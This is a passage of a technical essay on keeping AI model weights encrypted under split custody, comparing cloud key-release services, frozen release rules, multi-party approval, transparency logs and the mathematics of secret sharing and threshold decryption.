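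The grammar allows for comparisons such as "greater than or equal to", but according to Microsoft's 2024 documentation only "equals" works. A rule therefore cannot require firmware version 8 or later. It has to name version 8, and someone has to edit it when version 9 arrives. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* adds that a rule cannot yet nest `anyOf` inside `allOf`, although the grammar document gives examples of such nesting. Without it, a rule that accepts three versions of a program on two versions of the firmware needs six separate blocks. This is manageable, but it means more editing for whoever has permission to change the rule.

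### Four services compared

Amazon, Google and the open-source Trustee project offer services that do much the same job as Azure's.

| Service | Who verifies the attestation | What the rule matches | Does the key leave the service? | Who administers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Secure Key Release | Microsoft's attestation service | Claims in a signed token | Yes, encrypted to the machine | The customer's Azure administrators, on a service Microsoft runs |
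| AWS KMS with Nitro Enclaves | AWS's key service | The hash of the program's image | The wrapping key stays; the data key leaves, encrypted to the machine | The customer's AWS administrators, on a service Amazon runs |
| Google Confidential Space | Google's attestation service | The container's hash or a signature on it | The wrapping key stays; the data key leaves | The customer's Google Cloud administrators, on a service Google runs |
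| Trustee | Its own attestation service, with NVIDIA's for GPUs | Reference values, then a written policy | Yes, encrypted to the machine | Whoever runs the servers it sits on |

AWS KMS is Amazon's key management service, and a Nitro Enclave is an isolated virtual machine on Amazon's servers. The enclave sends the wrapped data key to KMS with a signed attestation document. According to AWS's documentation, KMS unwraps the data key and encrypts it to the public key in that document, using RSA, the only permitted method. KMS leaves the usual plaintext field empty in its response, and only the private key in the enclave can decrypt the result. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* describes the setting that lets a rule require a particular image hash. A newer feature, NitroTPM, extends similar attestation to Amazon's ordinary virtual machines.

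Google's Confidential Space runs containers, which are packaged programs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a developer building a container image and then signing its measurements. Google's attestation service checks the running machine and issues a token. Google's key service then decrypts the data key if the token meets the customer's conditions.

According to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, Trustee divides the job among three programs: one communicates with the machine and releases secrets, one verifies evidence, and one stores reference values. By default, Trustee refuses any request without valid TEE evidence. For GPUs, a version from the software company Red Hat relies on NVIDIA's cloud attestation service. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover* explains that this service holds the reference values for GPU firmware and checks the GPU's evidence against them. A developer that runs every part of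 Trustee itself would still depend on NVIDIA for that check.

A single successful request gives a machine more access if the wrapping key leaves the service. In Microsoft's worked example, the machine receives a private RSA key. If the developer used that key as its wrapping key, the machine can unwrap every data key encrypted under it, including those for later models, without making another request. On AWS, the machine receives one data key per request, and the service can refuse the next request.

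Attestation may also be easy to bypass entirely. On AWS, attested enclaves and ordinary users call the same Decrypt operation, which returns plaintext to a caller who sends no attestation document unless a condition in the policy requires one. AWS's *Require attestation to use an AWS KMS key* shows a policy that lets one account role decrypt only from an enclave with the approved hash. If an administrator adds a second policy statement without that condition, anyone it names can decrypt from a laptop. Azure keeps release separate from other operations, but Microsoft's sample key also permits plain decryption inside the vault, so an account with permission to use that operation could apparently unwrap the data key without attesting.

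Azure and AWS both require RSA for this step, so a developer that wants to follow the advice to move key transport to ML-KEM has to wait for the cloud company to support it. A developer using Trustee could change the code instead.

### Where the key service sits

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key service: the cloud company's own service, a server that belongs to the model owner, and the TEE that runs the model.

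The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient because it has built-in support for attestation. It keeps out a thief who has only the encrypted files, and the rule can keep out staff who run the inference machines. It does not protect against the model owner's cloud administrators, who can edit the rule, or against the cloud company. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the company "essentially has access" to the key service, both physically and over the network, and could bypass the service's policies. Amazon promises in its service terms that its staff cannot get into Nitro machines, and an outside security firm, NCC Group, has reviewed the design. That is useful evidence about those machines, but Amazon still controls the separate service that holds the keys.

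Moving the service to the model owner's server takes the keys away from the cloud company. The owner then has to build a secure key service, protect its internet connection to the cloud, and validate attestations correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a challenging task with room for mistakes. The move prevents an attacker from editing the policy through a stolen cloud account, but the server's administrators, or someone who steals their passwords, can still change the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore seem to overstate the benefit when they say this option eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. If the model runs in a Nitro Enclave, Amazon also controls the signatures on the attestations, so it could in principle get the owner's server to release the key to a fake enclave.

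The third option puts the key service inside the TEE with the model. The TEE generates the key, which never leaves, so neither the cloud company nor the model owner holds it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this arrangement. Security still depends on the chip maker and on anyone who can get leaky software approved to run in that TEE.

This option is difficult in practice because some of today's TEEs have no permanent storage and no repeatable source of secret random numbers, so a key that the TEE generates may exist only in its encrypted memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the machine on all the time. If it loses power, the key disappears and the encrypted weights become useless. The owner could guard against this by keeping a spare key or an unencrypted copy of the weights, but then it could again access the weights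 alone. Alternatively, several TEEs could hold the key or pieces of it, so that one failure does not destroy it.

NVIDIA's design does not fit neatly into any of the three. In the version for virtual machines, the model provider loads its keys and release rule into an "on-prem" key management system, presumably at the customer's site. The provider would then control the release rule on a system housed in the customer's building. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against such an arrangement if only software protects the keys, because whoever hosts the service could extract them and decrypt the weights. A tamper-resistant HSM would make this much harder. NVIDIA seems to recognise the problem. Its *Reference Implementations* builds one version of the architecture almost entirely from open-source parts but requires a hardware-backed product for the key vault.

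### What the administrator can do

Under NVIDIA's threat model, the architecture should prevent a cluster administrator from reading the workload's memory, attaching a debugger to it, or finding the model's key in the places where Kubernetes normally stores secrets. A thief who copies the storage should get only ciphertext. The operator can still switch off the machine, block its network or refuse to start the program, but none of these actions reveals the weights.

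NVIDIA excludes physical attacks, side channels, malicious provider images, bugs in the inference program and "a compromised attestation or key-release administrator". These exclusions matter more for split custody. In NVIDIA's setting, a malicious image mainly threatens the customer's data, because the provider already has the weights. Under split custody meant to exclude the provider, the same image could give the provider the weights.

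NVIDIA lists seven parties and rules out access to the weights or the model's internals for all of them except the model provider and the key-release authority. It trusts the key-release authority with everything except running the servers. The authority controls the reference values, the verifier's policy, the release rule and the configuration of the key store, which together determine who gets the key.

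An administrator with those powers can get the key without breaking any cryptography. For example, Trustee's default policy refuses the fake evidence that Trustee's test tool sends, but an administrator who replaced that policy with one that accepts everything could use the tool to fetch the key on an ordinary laptop. *Chapter 3. Configure* shows that Red Hat's version keeps the policies and reference values in Kubernetes configuration files, so anyone with permission to edit those files has much the same power. Keeping the wrapping key in an HSM stops the administrator from copying it off a disk, but the HSM will still unwrap the data key when the release service requests it.

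Fixing the rule in advance does not solve this by itself. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a file format for weights that carries its own release rule. The format encrypts each weight matrix with a separate data key, wraps those keys under a master key, and puts the rule in the file's header, which the developer signs. The key broker checks the signature before applying the rule, so no one can loosen the conditions unnoticed by editing the file. However, the broker also has the master key, so an administrator who controls the broker could skip the check and unwrap all the data keys. The paper assumes the broker is trustworthy and leaves its protection out of scope.

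Logging decisions and limiting the service's time online both help somewhat. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* requires the service to record the key, the request and the policy version whenever it releases or refuses a key. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a machine needs to decrypt the weights, which leaves an intruder less time to act. But logs don't prevent theft, and an administrator who can connect the service can choose when to do so.

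A plain key release service can therefore keep the weights from the host's operator, provided the hardware resists the attacks in the previous section, but the service's own administrator can still decrypt them alone. In NVIDIA's architecture, that administrator is the model provider or a company it has hired. Hiring a company could take this power away from the provider's staff, but the company's staff would then have it.

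## Who can change the release rule or the approved software

Anyone who can edit a release rule can get the key, because they can write a rule that they satisfy. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a thief with a stolen AWS administrator account needs only to edit the key policy to get the key, even though the enclave, the attestation and the encryption all work as designed.

More people can change the release rule than a glance at the key's policy suggests. According to AWS, replacing that policy requires the `kms:PutKeyPolicy` permission, and the request must come from the account that owns the key. Anyone who has that permission, or can grant it to themselves, can therefore decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention social engineering, compromised workstations, leaked access tokens and recruited insiders as ways for an attacker to gain such a person's access. The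 developer's management can also tell an administrator to make the change.

### A leaking program with a valid signature

Suppose nobody can edit the rule, and it releases the key to any program the developer has signed. The developer takes its ordinary inference program, adds a few lines that send the decrypted weights to another server, signs the result as version 2, and starts it on a genuine machine. The service sends the key because the signature is valid.

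In February 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write and sign a version of the iPhone's operating system without the usual limits on guessing a passcode, so that the FBI could get into a dead gunman's phone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after someone else unlocked the phone. The phone would have accepted the altered software because it trusted Apple's signature. A developer whose signature alone approves software could receive a similar order about its weights.

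The alternative is a rule that requires one exact measurement. Most platforms support both kinds of rule. Intel's older SGX technology reports a hash of the program and a hash of the signer's public key, and AWS's enclaves do much the same. Microsoft's published sample token for Azure contains the launch measurement, digests of signing keys and several firmware versions, so a rule could test any of them.

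| What happens | Rule names an exact measurement | Rule names a signer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer fixes a bug | No key until somebody edits the rule | Key released at once |
| The developer signs a program that copies out the weights | No key until somebody edits the rule | Key released at once |
| A thief steals the signing key | No effect on the rule | The thief can approve any program |
| An old approved program turns out to have a security hole | Key released until somebody removes the hash | Key released, unless the rule sets a minimum version |

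The first two rows have the same answers because neither a hash nor a signature shows what a program does. A rule that names an exact measurement gives someone a chance to inspect the program before the service accepts it. But if the developer can edit the rule alone, its administrator can change the measurement in perhaps a minute.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attacks, in which the attacker starts a retired version of the approved program, breaks in through a known vulnerability, and takes the key from inside. This works whenever the owner retires a program without removing it from the policy. A signer rule is especially exposed because it may accept every version the developer has ever signed. Requiring a minimum version number would solve this, but Azure's rules cannot yet do so.

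### Freezing the rule

Azure customers can mark a release rule as immutable. According to Microsoft's *az keyvault key*, nobody can then change the rule or reset the mark. The option is off by default and in Microsoft's sample key. When it is on, someone who steals an administrator account can't loosen the rule. They can still disable or delete the key, which could put the model out of service but doesn't reveal the weights.

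This is a real improvement, but a developer would have to close several gaps around it:

- The rule governs only the export of the key. Administrators can update the separate list of permitted operations, and Microsoft does not say whether freezing the rule freezes that list too. If it doesn't, an administrator could switch on `unwrapKey` and bypass attestation.
- Administrators can back up a key and restore it later, in the same subscription and region, with the attributes and access policies it had. A backup from before the freeze would presumably bring back the editable rule. It is safer to freeze the rule when creating the key, which Azure allows.
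- Azure can import keys from outside, in which case the developer may still have the original. The key should start its life inside the vault.
- The rule names an attestation service, and Microsoft lets customers run a private instance of its own. That instance has a policy of its own, which the release freeze does not cover. The token includes a hash of the policy, so the frozen rule should require a particular hash.

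An outsider would also want to confirm that the rule has been frozen. Azure's signed reply to a successful release contains the rule and shows whether it is immutable, so a custodian could ask to see one from a test machine. The custodian would still have to trust Microsoft, which runs the vault and signs the reply.

Freezing a bad rule makes matters worse. Microsoft's sample rule, which names no program, would accept leaking programs until somebody deleted the key.

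Amazon has no equivalent switch for key policies. It normally rejects a new policy that would stop the person making the change from editing the policy again, but that person can turn this check off and set a policy that none of the customer's staff can edit. However, Amazon tells customers who lock themselves out this way to contact its support team to regain access, so Amazon can apparently undo the freeze. Google's conditions for Confidential Space are settings in the customer's cloud project. An administrator with sufficient privileges can edit them, and Google does not appear to offer a way to freeze them.

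### Destroying the administrators' cards

Apple's iCloud Keychain backs up users' passwords. Clusters of HSMs guard the backups and allow ten wrong guesses at a user's code before they destroy the record. Apple put that limit in the HSMs' firmware and says it destroyed the smart cards needed to change the firmware. Ivan Krstić, who led the company's security engineering, told the Black Hat conference in 2016 that Apple had put the cards through a blender.

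The same method could protect weights only if the HSM itself checked attestations. If a separate release service applies the rule, destroying the HSM's cards would not make the rule any harder to change. The developer would have to load the attestation checks, the rule and the chip makers' root certificates into the HSM, then destroy the means of changing any of them.

Outsiders also need reason to believe that the credentials were destroyed. They cannot tell from a card shredded in a blender whether another copy exists, so people who don't work for the developer should watch the HSM's setup from the moment it creates its first credentials. Even if no copy survives, the HSM's manufacturer may still be able to sign new firmware for it.

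Apple could do this because a failure does its users little harm. If someone tampers with a cluster, the cluster deletes its key and Apple asks the affected users to enrol again, which they can do because their phones still have the passwords. A developer whose key was deleted would lose its model unless it kept another copy of the weights, and it could then access that copy on its own. Under RAND's irrecoverable key policy for its highest security level, the developer accepts the risk of losing the model.

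### Patching a frozen system

Freezing the rule also prevents the developer from correcting its mistakes. Microsoft's sample token lists AMD firmware version 8. Suppose a developer freezes a rule that requires exactly version 8, and AMD then releases version 9 to block an attack like Mior, which let a malicious host read protected memory. The rule would then allow the key to be released only to machines that were still vulnerable. Leaving the firmware version out of the rule would let the developer install the fix, but an attacker could then use an unpatched machine to request the key.

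The same goes for the approved program. If researchers find a vulnerability in it, the service will keep sending the key to that program, and no one can approve the repaired version. Disabling the key stops its release but also takes the model offline.

A rule that names today's processors also excludes newer ones, so the weights become harder to run as the old machines wear out. A service permanently limited to today's ECDSA signatures would refuse a chip that uses post-quantum signatures. If someone broke ECDSA, the service could also fail suddenly, because it would keep accepting forged signatures. The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 makes that risk harder to dismiss.

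Any way to move the weights from an immutable release rule to a new one is in effect a way to change the rule. For example, a developer might build a migration function into the approved program that hands the data key to a successor program under a new rule. Someone then has to decide which successor is legitimate, and if the developer can decide alone, it can choose a program that leaks the weights.

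The conflict is less severe for a model with a short commercial life. Developers replace their leading models often, and each new model can have a new key and a new frozen rule. A developer might accept running one model on increasingly outdated software for a year, knowing it could destroy the key if a serious security hole appeared. A frozen rule would be a poor choice for weights that a company expects to run for ten years.

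Smaller programs need fewer patches. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest writing the enclave program as a generic loader that can run many models, built from an empty base image with only the libraries it needs. They think a well-designed loader might not need frequent changes. On NVIDIA's platform, however, the approved software also includes an operating system and a GPU driver, which the developer cannot shrink nearly as much.

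A more promising compromise would let one person remove a measurement from the rule immediately but require several parties to add one. Removing a measurement can only deny the key to a machine that would otherwise get it, so an administrator who abused this power could interrupt the service but could not read the weights. This works only if the rule is a plain list of allowed measurements. If the rule instead allowed everything except certain versions, deleting a line could let more machines in.

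### Requiring several parties to approve a measurement

If somebody must be able to add measurements, the remaining option is to prevent anyone from doing it alone. The service can require signatures from, say, the developer and two outside organisations before it accepts a new program. Then neither the developer nor someone who steals its signing key can approve a leaking program alone. A later section covers how an HSM enforces such a quorum. The difficulty here is what the approvers are supposed to check.

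A simple arrangement would be to keep the key in an AWS account that belongs to an outside custodian, with a policy that lets the developer's enclaves decrypt if they attest correctly. The developer's administrators could not edit that policy, because AWS accepts policy changes only from the owning account. But the custodian's administrators could edit it and decrypt any copy of the encrypted weights they managed to get, so this arrangement moves the power from the developer to the custodian. Amazon keeps its own access either way. Requiring two separately owned accounts to take part would be better.

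Polygon, a blockchain company, makes a similar claim about the service that protects its customers' signing keys. It publishes the enclave's measurement and says that independent organisations operate the key policies, so that neither Polygon nor its infrastructure administrators can access a customer's key on their own. Polygon is describing its own product, and the claim depends on how independent those organisations are and whether any one of them could change enough of the policy to get a key. Still, at least one company is marketing a service on the principle that the operator should not control the release rule.

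Joint approval takes time. A developer that updates its software monthly on four types of server would submit 48 measurements a year, most of them for routine changes to drivers and libraries. Approvers who get a request nearly every week, often marked urgent, may start signing without looking, which provides little more protection than leaving approval to the developer's own administrator.

### Matching the program to its source code

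An approver who receives only a hash cannot review the software it identifies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to audit the source code, which would be either jointly owned or public. Even a perfect audit does not show that the running program was built from that source. They write that one party's control of the build is enough to break the assurance, because that party could have added something after the audit.

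A reproducible build lets each approver check that the developer's image matches the published source. The developer publishes the source, the exact tool versions and the finished image. Each approver builds the image independently and compares hashes. If the hashes match, the approver can sign the developer's measurement and discard its own build. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that every stage has to be reproducible, including compiling the program, packing it into a container, and packaging the container for the enclave. A single timestamp that differs between two builds changes the hash.

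Their fallback is to compare the finished program with its source using binary analysis tools. This takes more judgement, and a reviewer can miss a well-hidden change. A third party could also build the program and vouch for it, but then everyone has to trust that party's build.

Two approvers who use the same compromised compiler will get matching hashes for the same compromised program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 demonstration that tools for building SGX enclaves came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, which would have let an attacker on the network replace them. Approvers should get their tools separately and check them. They cannot rebuild the closed-source parts of CUDA, so they can confirm that everyone has the same copy but not what is in it.

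The source code may also leak the weights, through a bug or a function that looks innocent. A reproducible build makes the source worth reviewing, but someone competent still has to check it for such leaks.

### Public logs of approved software

The remedies so far try to prevent a malicious update, whereas a transparency log makes one visible. The log is a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot remove them unnoticed. Apple uses one for Private Cloud Compute, a system it announced in 2024 to run AI requests from its customers' devices on its own servers. Apple logs the measurement of every software release, and a customer's device encrypts its request only to servers running logged software. Apple also promised to publish the software images within 90 days so that researchers could inspect what the servers run.

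The log operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. It signs the root. To prove that a measurement is in the log, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree, and anyone can recompute the root from those. A log with a million entries has about 20 levels, so the proof takes

20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes.

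A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's. A key release service could demand both proofs before accepting a measurement.

A public log is much less useful for weights than for website certificates. If a company issues a false certificate, someone may spot it in the log, and browsers can stop accepting it. Once a leaking program has sent out the weights, removing its measurement from the rule doesn't bring them back. A log may still deter a developer that cares about its reputation, and it makes secret compliance with a government order harder. It would do little against a developer willing to be caught, because that developer can still decrypt the weights alone.

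It also matters where the log is checked. In Apple's system, millions of customers' devices check it and will not connect to unlogged software. Apple also writes the software on those devices, but researchers can examine it. With encrypted weights, a single key release service performs the check, and its administrator could replace it with a version that skips the log. The service should therefore run in a TEE, with the wrapping key available only to the approved version. Someone must then approve new versions of the service, so the same remedies and the same patching conflict apply there too.

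### Witnesses who sign the log

A log's operator could keep two logs, showing the key release service one that includes the leaking program and everyone else one that doesn't. Both would have valid signatures, and the service may have no other source to check its log against, particularly if the attacker controls its network connection.

Ewa Syta, Bryan Ford and colleagues proposed witness cosigning in 2016 to deal with this. Independent witnesses sign each statement alongside the authority that issues it, and the recipient refuses a statement with too few signatures. Their prototype, CoSi, combined the signatures of more than 8,000 witnesses in under two seconds, so using many witnesses can be practical. The recipient can check the combined signature without contacting anyone, which is useful for a machine whose network the attacker controls.

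Suppose there are n witnesses and the service requires signatures from k of them. Two conflicting logs would need 2k signatures in total, so at least

2k − n

witnesses must have signed both. With 15 witnesses and a threshold of 11, that means 7. An honest witness signs a new root only if it extends the last one it signed, so showing two logs to two audiences would take at least seven dishonest witnesses. If the threshold were 7, the operator could get each log signed by a different group of honest witnesses and nobody would have broken a rule.

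This basic check confirms that everybody sees the same log, but it does not cover what the software does. Witnesses would sign a leaking program as long as the developer logged it openly. In 2017, Ford and other researchers introduced CHAINIAC, a system in which witnesses also rebuild the software from its source before signing. If the release rule requires their signatures, these witnesses can block software by refusing to sign, which makes them more like the approvers in the joint scheme and gives them the same workload.

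### Delays and blockchains

A delay before new software is accepted can help outsiders prevent misuse of the key, provided they have the power to block the software. If a new measurement becomes valid 14 days after it enters the log, outsiders have two weeks to examine the program before it can receive the key. If they can only complain, the developer can wait out the 14 days and decrypt the weights without anyone else's consent.

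If a developer finds a security hole in the approved program, a two-week delay on updates would force it to either run the vulnerable version until the patch takes effect or shut the model down. An emergency exception would avoid this, but whoever declares emergencies could then immediately approve a program that leaks the weights. It seems reasonable to let approvers waive the delay only by a larger majority than a normal update needs.

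A period for undoing changes provides much weaker protection. Fortanix lets customers of its key service make sensitive key operations reversible for 7 to 180 days. This is useful when someone destroys a key by mistake, but it would not help after an improper release, because the recipient would already have the key.

The open-source project dstack records approvals on a blockchain. Its key service runs in a TEE and gives an application its keys only if a smart contract, a program stored on the chain, lists the hash of the application's configuration. Adding a hash takes a public transaction, so a cloud administrator cannot quietly change the list. The contract's owner controls who can add one. If the owner is one person with one signing key, that person can approve a leaking program. The owner may instead be another contract that requires several signatures and a waiting period.

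The blockchain is therefore a good place to enforce joint approval and delays, but it doesn't supply independent approvers. It also adds a point of failure, because the key service has to read the chain over a network that the machine's host may control. A malicious host could show the service an old state in which a retired program is still on the list, so the service must check that what it reads is genuine and recent. Some developers will be reluctant to make access to their most valuable asset depend on a public blockchain.

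### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released an open format for such rules in September 2026. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the release as a developer preview with a specification, a software kit and 91 tests. Imran Siddique, the company's chief platform officer, explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

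The manifest is a document that travels with a model. It identifies the weights, lists the exact measurements of the approved serving software, and specifies the evidence the hardware must supply. The model's builder and a custodian, who operates the key release service, both sign it. The service stores the identity of the manifest it should follow. Otherwise, a machine could submit a different manifest for it to apply, one that is properly signed but out of date or meant for something else.

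In a small test by Siddique, the program released the key for a request with the approved measurement and refused a request with a changed measurement, because the new value was not on the list. The key was a placeholder and the attestations were synthetic, so the test covers the program's logic but not the hardware. The same is true of the 91 public tests, which also skip cryptographic verification of GPUs. OPAQUE says it separately ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, according to Pogorelec. It also says two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to check the kit, but every developer still has to make its own serving software reproducible.

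The format deals with stale approvals by requiring a machine that has received the key to renew its authorisation at set intervals. A machine that fails to renew must stop serving the model and erase the key. Removing a measurement from the list could then affect machines that are already running, which most of the remedies above cannot do. But the approved program must erase the key, and an attacker who has broken into the machine may already have copied it. Siddique also acknowledges that a change of state in the software does not prove that the key is gone from memory.

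Siddique is equally direct about the limits of the list. An approved program with an export function "still has that function".

The requirement for two signatures is the format's most useful feature for split custody. If the custodian is independent and the service enforces the requirement, the builder alone cannot add a leaking program to the list. If the builder acts as its own custodian, both signatures come from the same company. Even an independent custodian runs the service that enforces the requirement, so one of its administrators could point the service at a different manifest or remove the check, and the key could then leave without the builder's signature. OPAQUE designed the format to protect a builder's model from the builder's customers, so it gave less attention to protecting the model from the builder.

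## The mathematics of splitting a key

OPAQUE's manifest needs two signatures, but one service still holds the whole key that the manifest governs. If the key is split, the administrator of a machine with only one share can't steal anything useful from it. The mathematics of storing a key in pieces dates from the 1970s and is very solid. It is harder to create a key and use it without ever putting the pieces together.

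### Splitting with XOR

The simplest method uses XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. To split a key K among n holders, a computer generates n − 1 random strings as long as K, which become the first shares, and calculates the last share from them:

sₙ = K ⊕ s₁ ⊕ … ⊕ sₙ₋₁.

XORing all n shares gives K back, because each random string appears twice and cancels out. For a four-bit key 1011 and random shares 0110 and 1100, the last share is 0001. Someone who lacks one share learns nothing about the key, because the missing share could be any string and each possibility gives a different key.

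Every holder has a veto, but losing a single share destroys the key. A developer that kept a spare copy would defeat the purpose of splitting the key.

If each holder has several pieces, the key can be recovered when some holders are absent, but the number of pieces grows quickly. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For every group of five, there must be a lock that none of them can open, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

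### Shamir's scheme

Shamir's solution gives each holder one share, whatever the size of the group. Two points determine a straight line, while a single point leaves the slope open. In the same way, k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1, and k − 1 points do not. To share a secret s, the dealer (whoever does the splitting) picks random coefficients and forms

f(x) = s + a₁x + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹.

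Holder 1 receives f(1), holder 2 receives f(2), and so on. The secret is f(0), which nobody receives. The dealer works modulo a prime, keeping only the remainder after division by that prime, because in ordinary arithmetic the size of a share would reveal information about the secret.

Suppose any two of three holders should be able to recover the secret 5. Working modulo 17, the dealer picks the random coefficient 3:

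f(x) = 5 + 3x, so the shares are f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11 and f(3) = 14.

Holders 1 and 3 can recover the secret with Lagrange interpolation, which multiplies each share by a coefficient and adds the results. The coefficient for holder i is the product of j / (j − i) over the other participating holders j. Dividing by 2 modulo 17 means multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 1. The coefficients are therefore

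λ₁ = 3 / (3 − 1) = 3 × 9 = 27 ≡ 10

λ₃ = 1 / (1 − 3) = −9 ≡ 8

and the secret is

10 × 8 + 8 × 14 = 192 = 11 × 17 + 5 ≡ 5.

Holder 1 alone knows only that s + a₁ ≡ 8. If the secret were 0, the coefficient would be 8; if it were 12, the coefficient would be 13. Each of the seventeen possible secrets fits exactly one coefficient, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any of them, so holder 1 knows no more than before. (The dealer has to allow a coefficient of zero here. Otherwise holder 1 could rule out 8 as the secret.)

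A real 256-bit key needs a prime a little larger than 2²⁵⁶, and each share is about as long as the key. Shamir wrote in his abstract that k − 1 shares reveal "absolutely no information", and this holds however much computing power an attacker has. Neither a quantum computer nor the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 would help.

Any n − k + 1 holders can block decryption by refusing to take part. In a three-of-five scheme, that number is also three. If a fire destroys two of the five shares and a thief obtains two of the remaining three, the thief learns nothing about the key. The owner can still recover it, provided the thief only copied the shares and left the originals in place.

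### Whoever creates or reassembles the key has held all of it

A dealer has the secret before splitting it. If a developer generates the data key, splits it among five custodians and announces that it has deleted the original, the custodians have to trust that it did. They also have to trust that neither the employee who ran the splitting program nor anyone who had broken into that computer kept a copy. Shamir's scheme protects a key very well from its custodians, but for encrypted weights the main party to exclude is the developer, who is usually the dealer.

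The problem returns when somebody needs the key, because the custodians send their shares to one machine, which calculates the whole key and can keep a copy. If it does, its operator can use the key without the quorum. Some HSM products use Shamir's scheme and reassemble the key inside the device, so their users rely on the device to keep the key inside.

Custodians might also want the key for themselves. Desmedt and Slinko (2019), in *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing*, discuss a result by Halpern and Teague about holders who each want the secret and prefer that few others learn it. If two holders in a three-of-five scheme have revealed their shares to everyone, a third can combine those shares with its own and learn the secret. If it keeps its own share private, the first two do not learn the secret. Withholding a share is never worse for a holder than revealing it, so no holder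 reveals one.

Desmedt and Slinko argue that many real holders of key shares are approving a joint action and may have good reason to refuse. They give the example of the Soviet Union, where at least two of three top officials had to activate their nuclear suitcases to launch a missile. Custodians of weights should have the same role, so they need a way to approve one use of the key without any of them getting the key itself.

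### Generating a key in pieces

Distributed key generation needs no single dealer because every holder acts as the dealer for part of the key. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, describe the result as shares of a new key that nobody assembles in one place.

Each holder picks a random polynomial of its own, sends one value to each of the others over a private channel, and adds up the values it receives. Here are three holders, any two of whom should be able to use the key, again working modulo 17:

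| Who picks the polynomial | Polynomial | Value for holder 1 | Value for holder 2 | Value for holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1 | 5 + 3x | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Holder 2 | 9 + 6x | 15 | 4 | 10 |
| Holder 3 | 2 + 4x | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| **Final share (the column's sum)** | 16 + 13x | **12** | **8** | **4** |

The private key is 5 + 9 + 2 = 16, but no holder has seen all three numbers and nobody has added them. The final shares lie on the combined polynomial, so the earlier formula still recovers the key from the shares of holders 1 and 3: 10 × 12 + 8 × 4 = 152 ≡ 16.

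The holders should commit to their choices before seeing anyone else's. Otherwise the last one to choose could influence the key. The holders also need to be separate in practice. If the developer supplies all three with a program that secretly sends it their polynomials, it can add up the constant terms and recover the key. Each holder therefore needs to check its software, just as the approvers of a measurement do.

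### Threshold decryption

Threshold decryption lets the holders unwrap a data key without reassembling the wrapping key. The classic example uses ElGamal encryption, which relies on the difficulty of working backwards from a power to its exponent. The scheme needs a number g whose powers repeat after q steps, where q is the prime used for the shares. For q = 17, g = 8 works modulo 103, because 8¹⁷ ≡ 1 (mod 103).

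1. Each holder publishes g raised to its polynomial's constant term. Multiplying these values gives the public key, h = gˣ, where x is the private key that nobody has. In the example, h = 8⁵ × 8⁹ × 8² = 8¹⁶ ≡ 13.
2. To wrap a message m, someone picks a random r and calculates c₁ = gʳ and c₂ = m × hʳ. For m = 30 and r = 2, this gives c₁ = 64 and c₂ = 23.
3. Each participating holder i raises c₁ to the power of its share sᵢ. The result, dᵢ = c₁^sᵢ, is a partial decryption. Holder 1 calculates 64¹² ≡ 72 and holder 3 calculates 64⁴ ≡ 61.
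4. Whoever is combining the answers raises each to its Lagrange coefficient and multiplies them: d₁^λ₁ × d₃^λ₃ = c₁^(λ₁s₁ + λ₃s₃) = c₁ˣ = hʳ. Here, 72¹⁰ × 61⁸ ≡ 66.
5. Dividing c₂ by hʳ gives the message: 23 / 66 ≡ 30.

Real systems use numbers of at least 256 bits, usually on an elliptic curve. They also hash hʳ into a temporary AES key and encrypt the data key with that, since a data key is a string of bits rather than a power of g.

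The private key, 16, never appears in these steps, and the partial decryptions do not reveal the shares. The holders can therefore unwrap another data key later, and no one will have gained the ability to unwrap it without them.

Holders who answer any request can still be tricked. Suppose an attacker wants the data key for a dangerous model but expects the holders to refuse. The attacker picks a number t and submits c₁ × gᵗ, which looks like the wrapped key for a different, harmless model. The combined answer is hʳ⁺ᵗ, and dividing it by hᵗ gives hʳ, which opens the dangerous model's key. To prevent this, whoever wraps a data key can attach a proof that they know r, tied to a label naming the model, and holders can refuse requests without a valid proof. The attacker doesn't know r, so they can't produce a proof for r + t. Cryptographers call resistance to such tricks chosen-ciphertext (CCA)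 security, and holders should require it.

### Catching a holder who cheats

In Shamir's original scheme, one false share can produce the wrong key. If holder 3 in the first example submits 15 instead of 14, the formula gives 13 instead of 5. The holders would find out when the key failed to work, but with only two shares they could not tell which was false. A dishonest dealer could also hand out inconsistent shares, and nobody would notice until they needed the key.

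Verifiable secret sharing lets holders check. In a method that Paul Feldman published in 1987, the dealer publishes g raised to each coefficient of the polynomial. Holder 1, who picked 5 + 3x, would publish 8⁵ ≡ 14 and 8³ ≡ 100. Holder 2 received the value 11 and can test it:

8¹¹ ≡ 23 and 14 × 100² ≡ 23.

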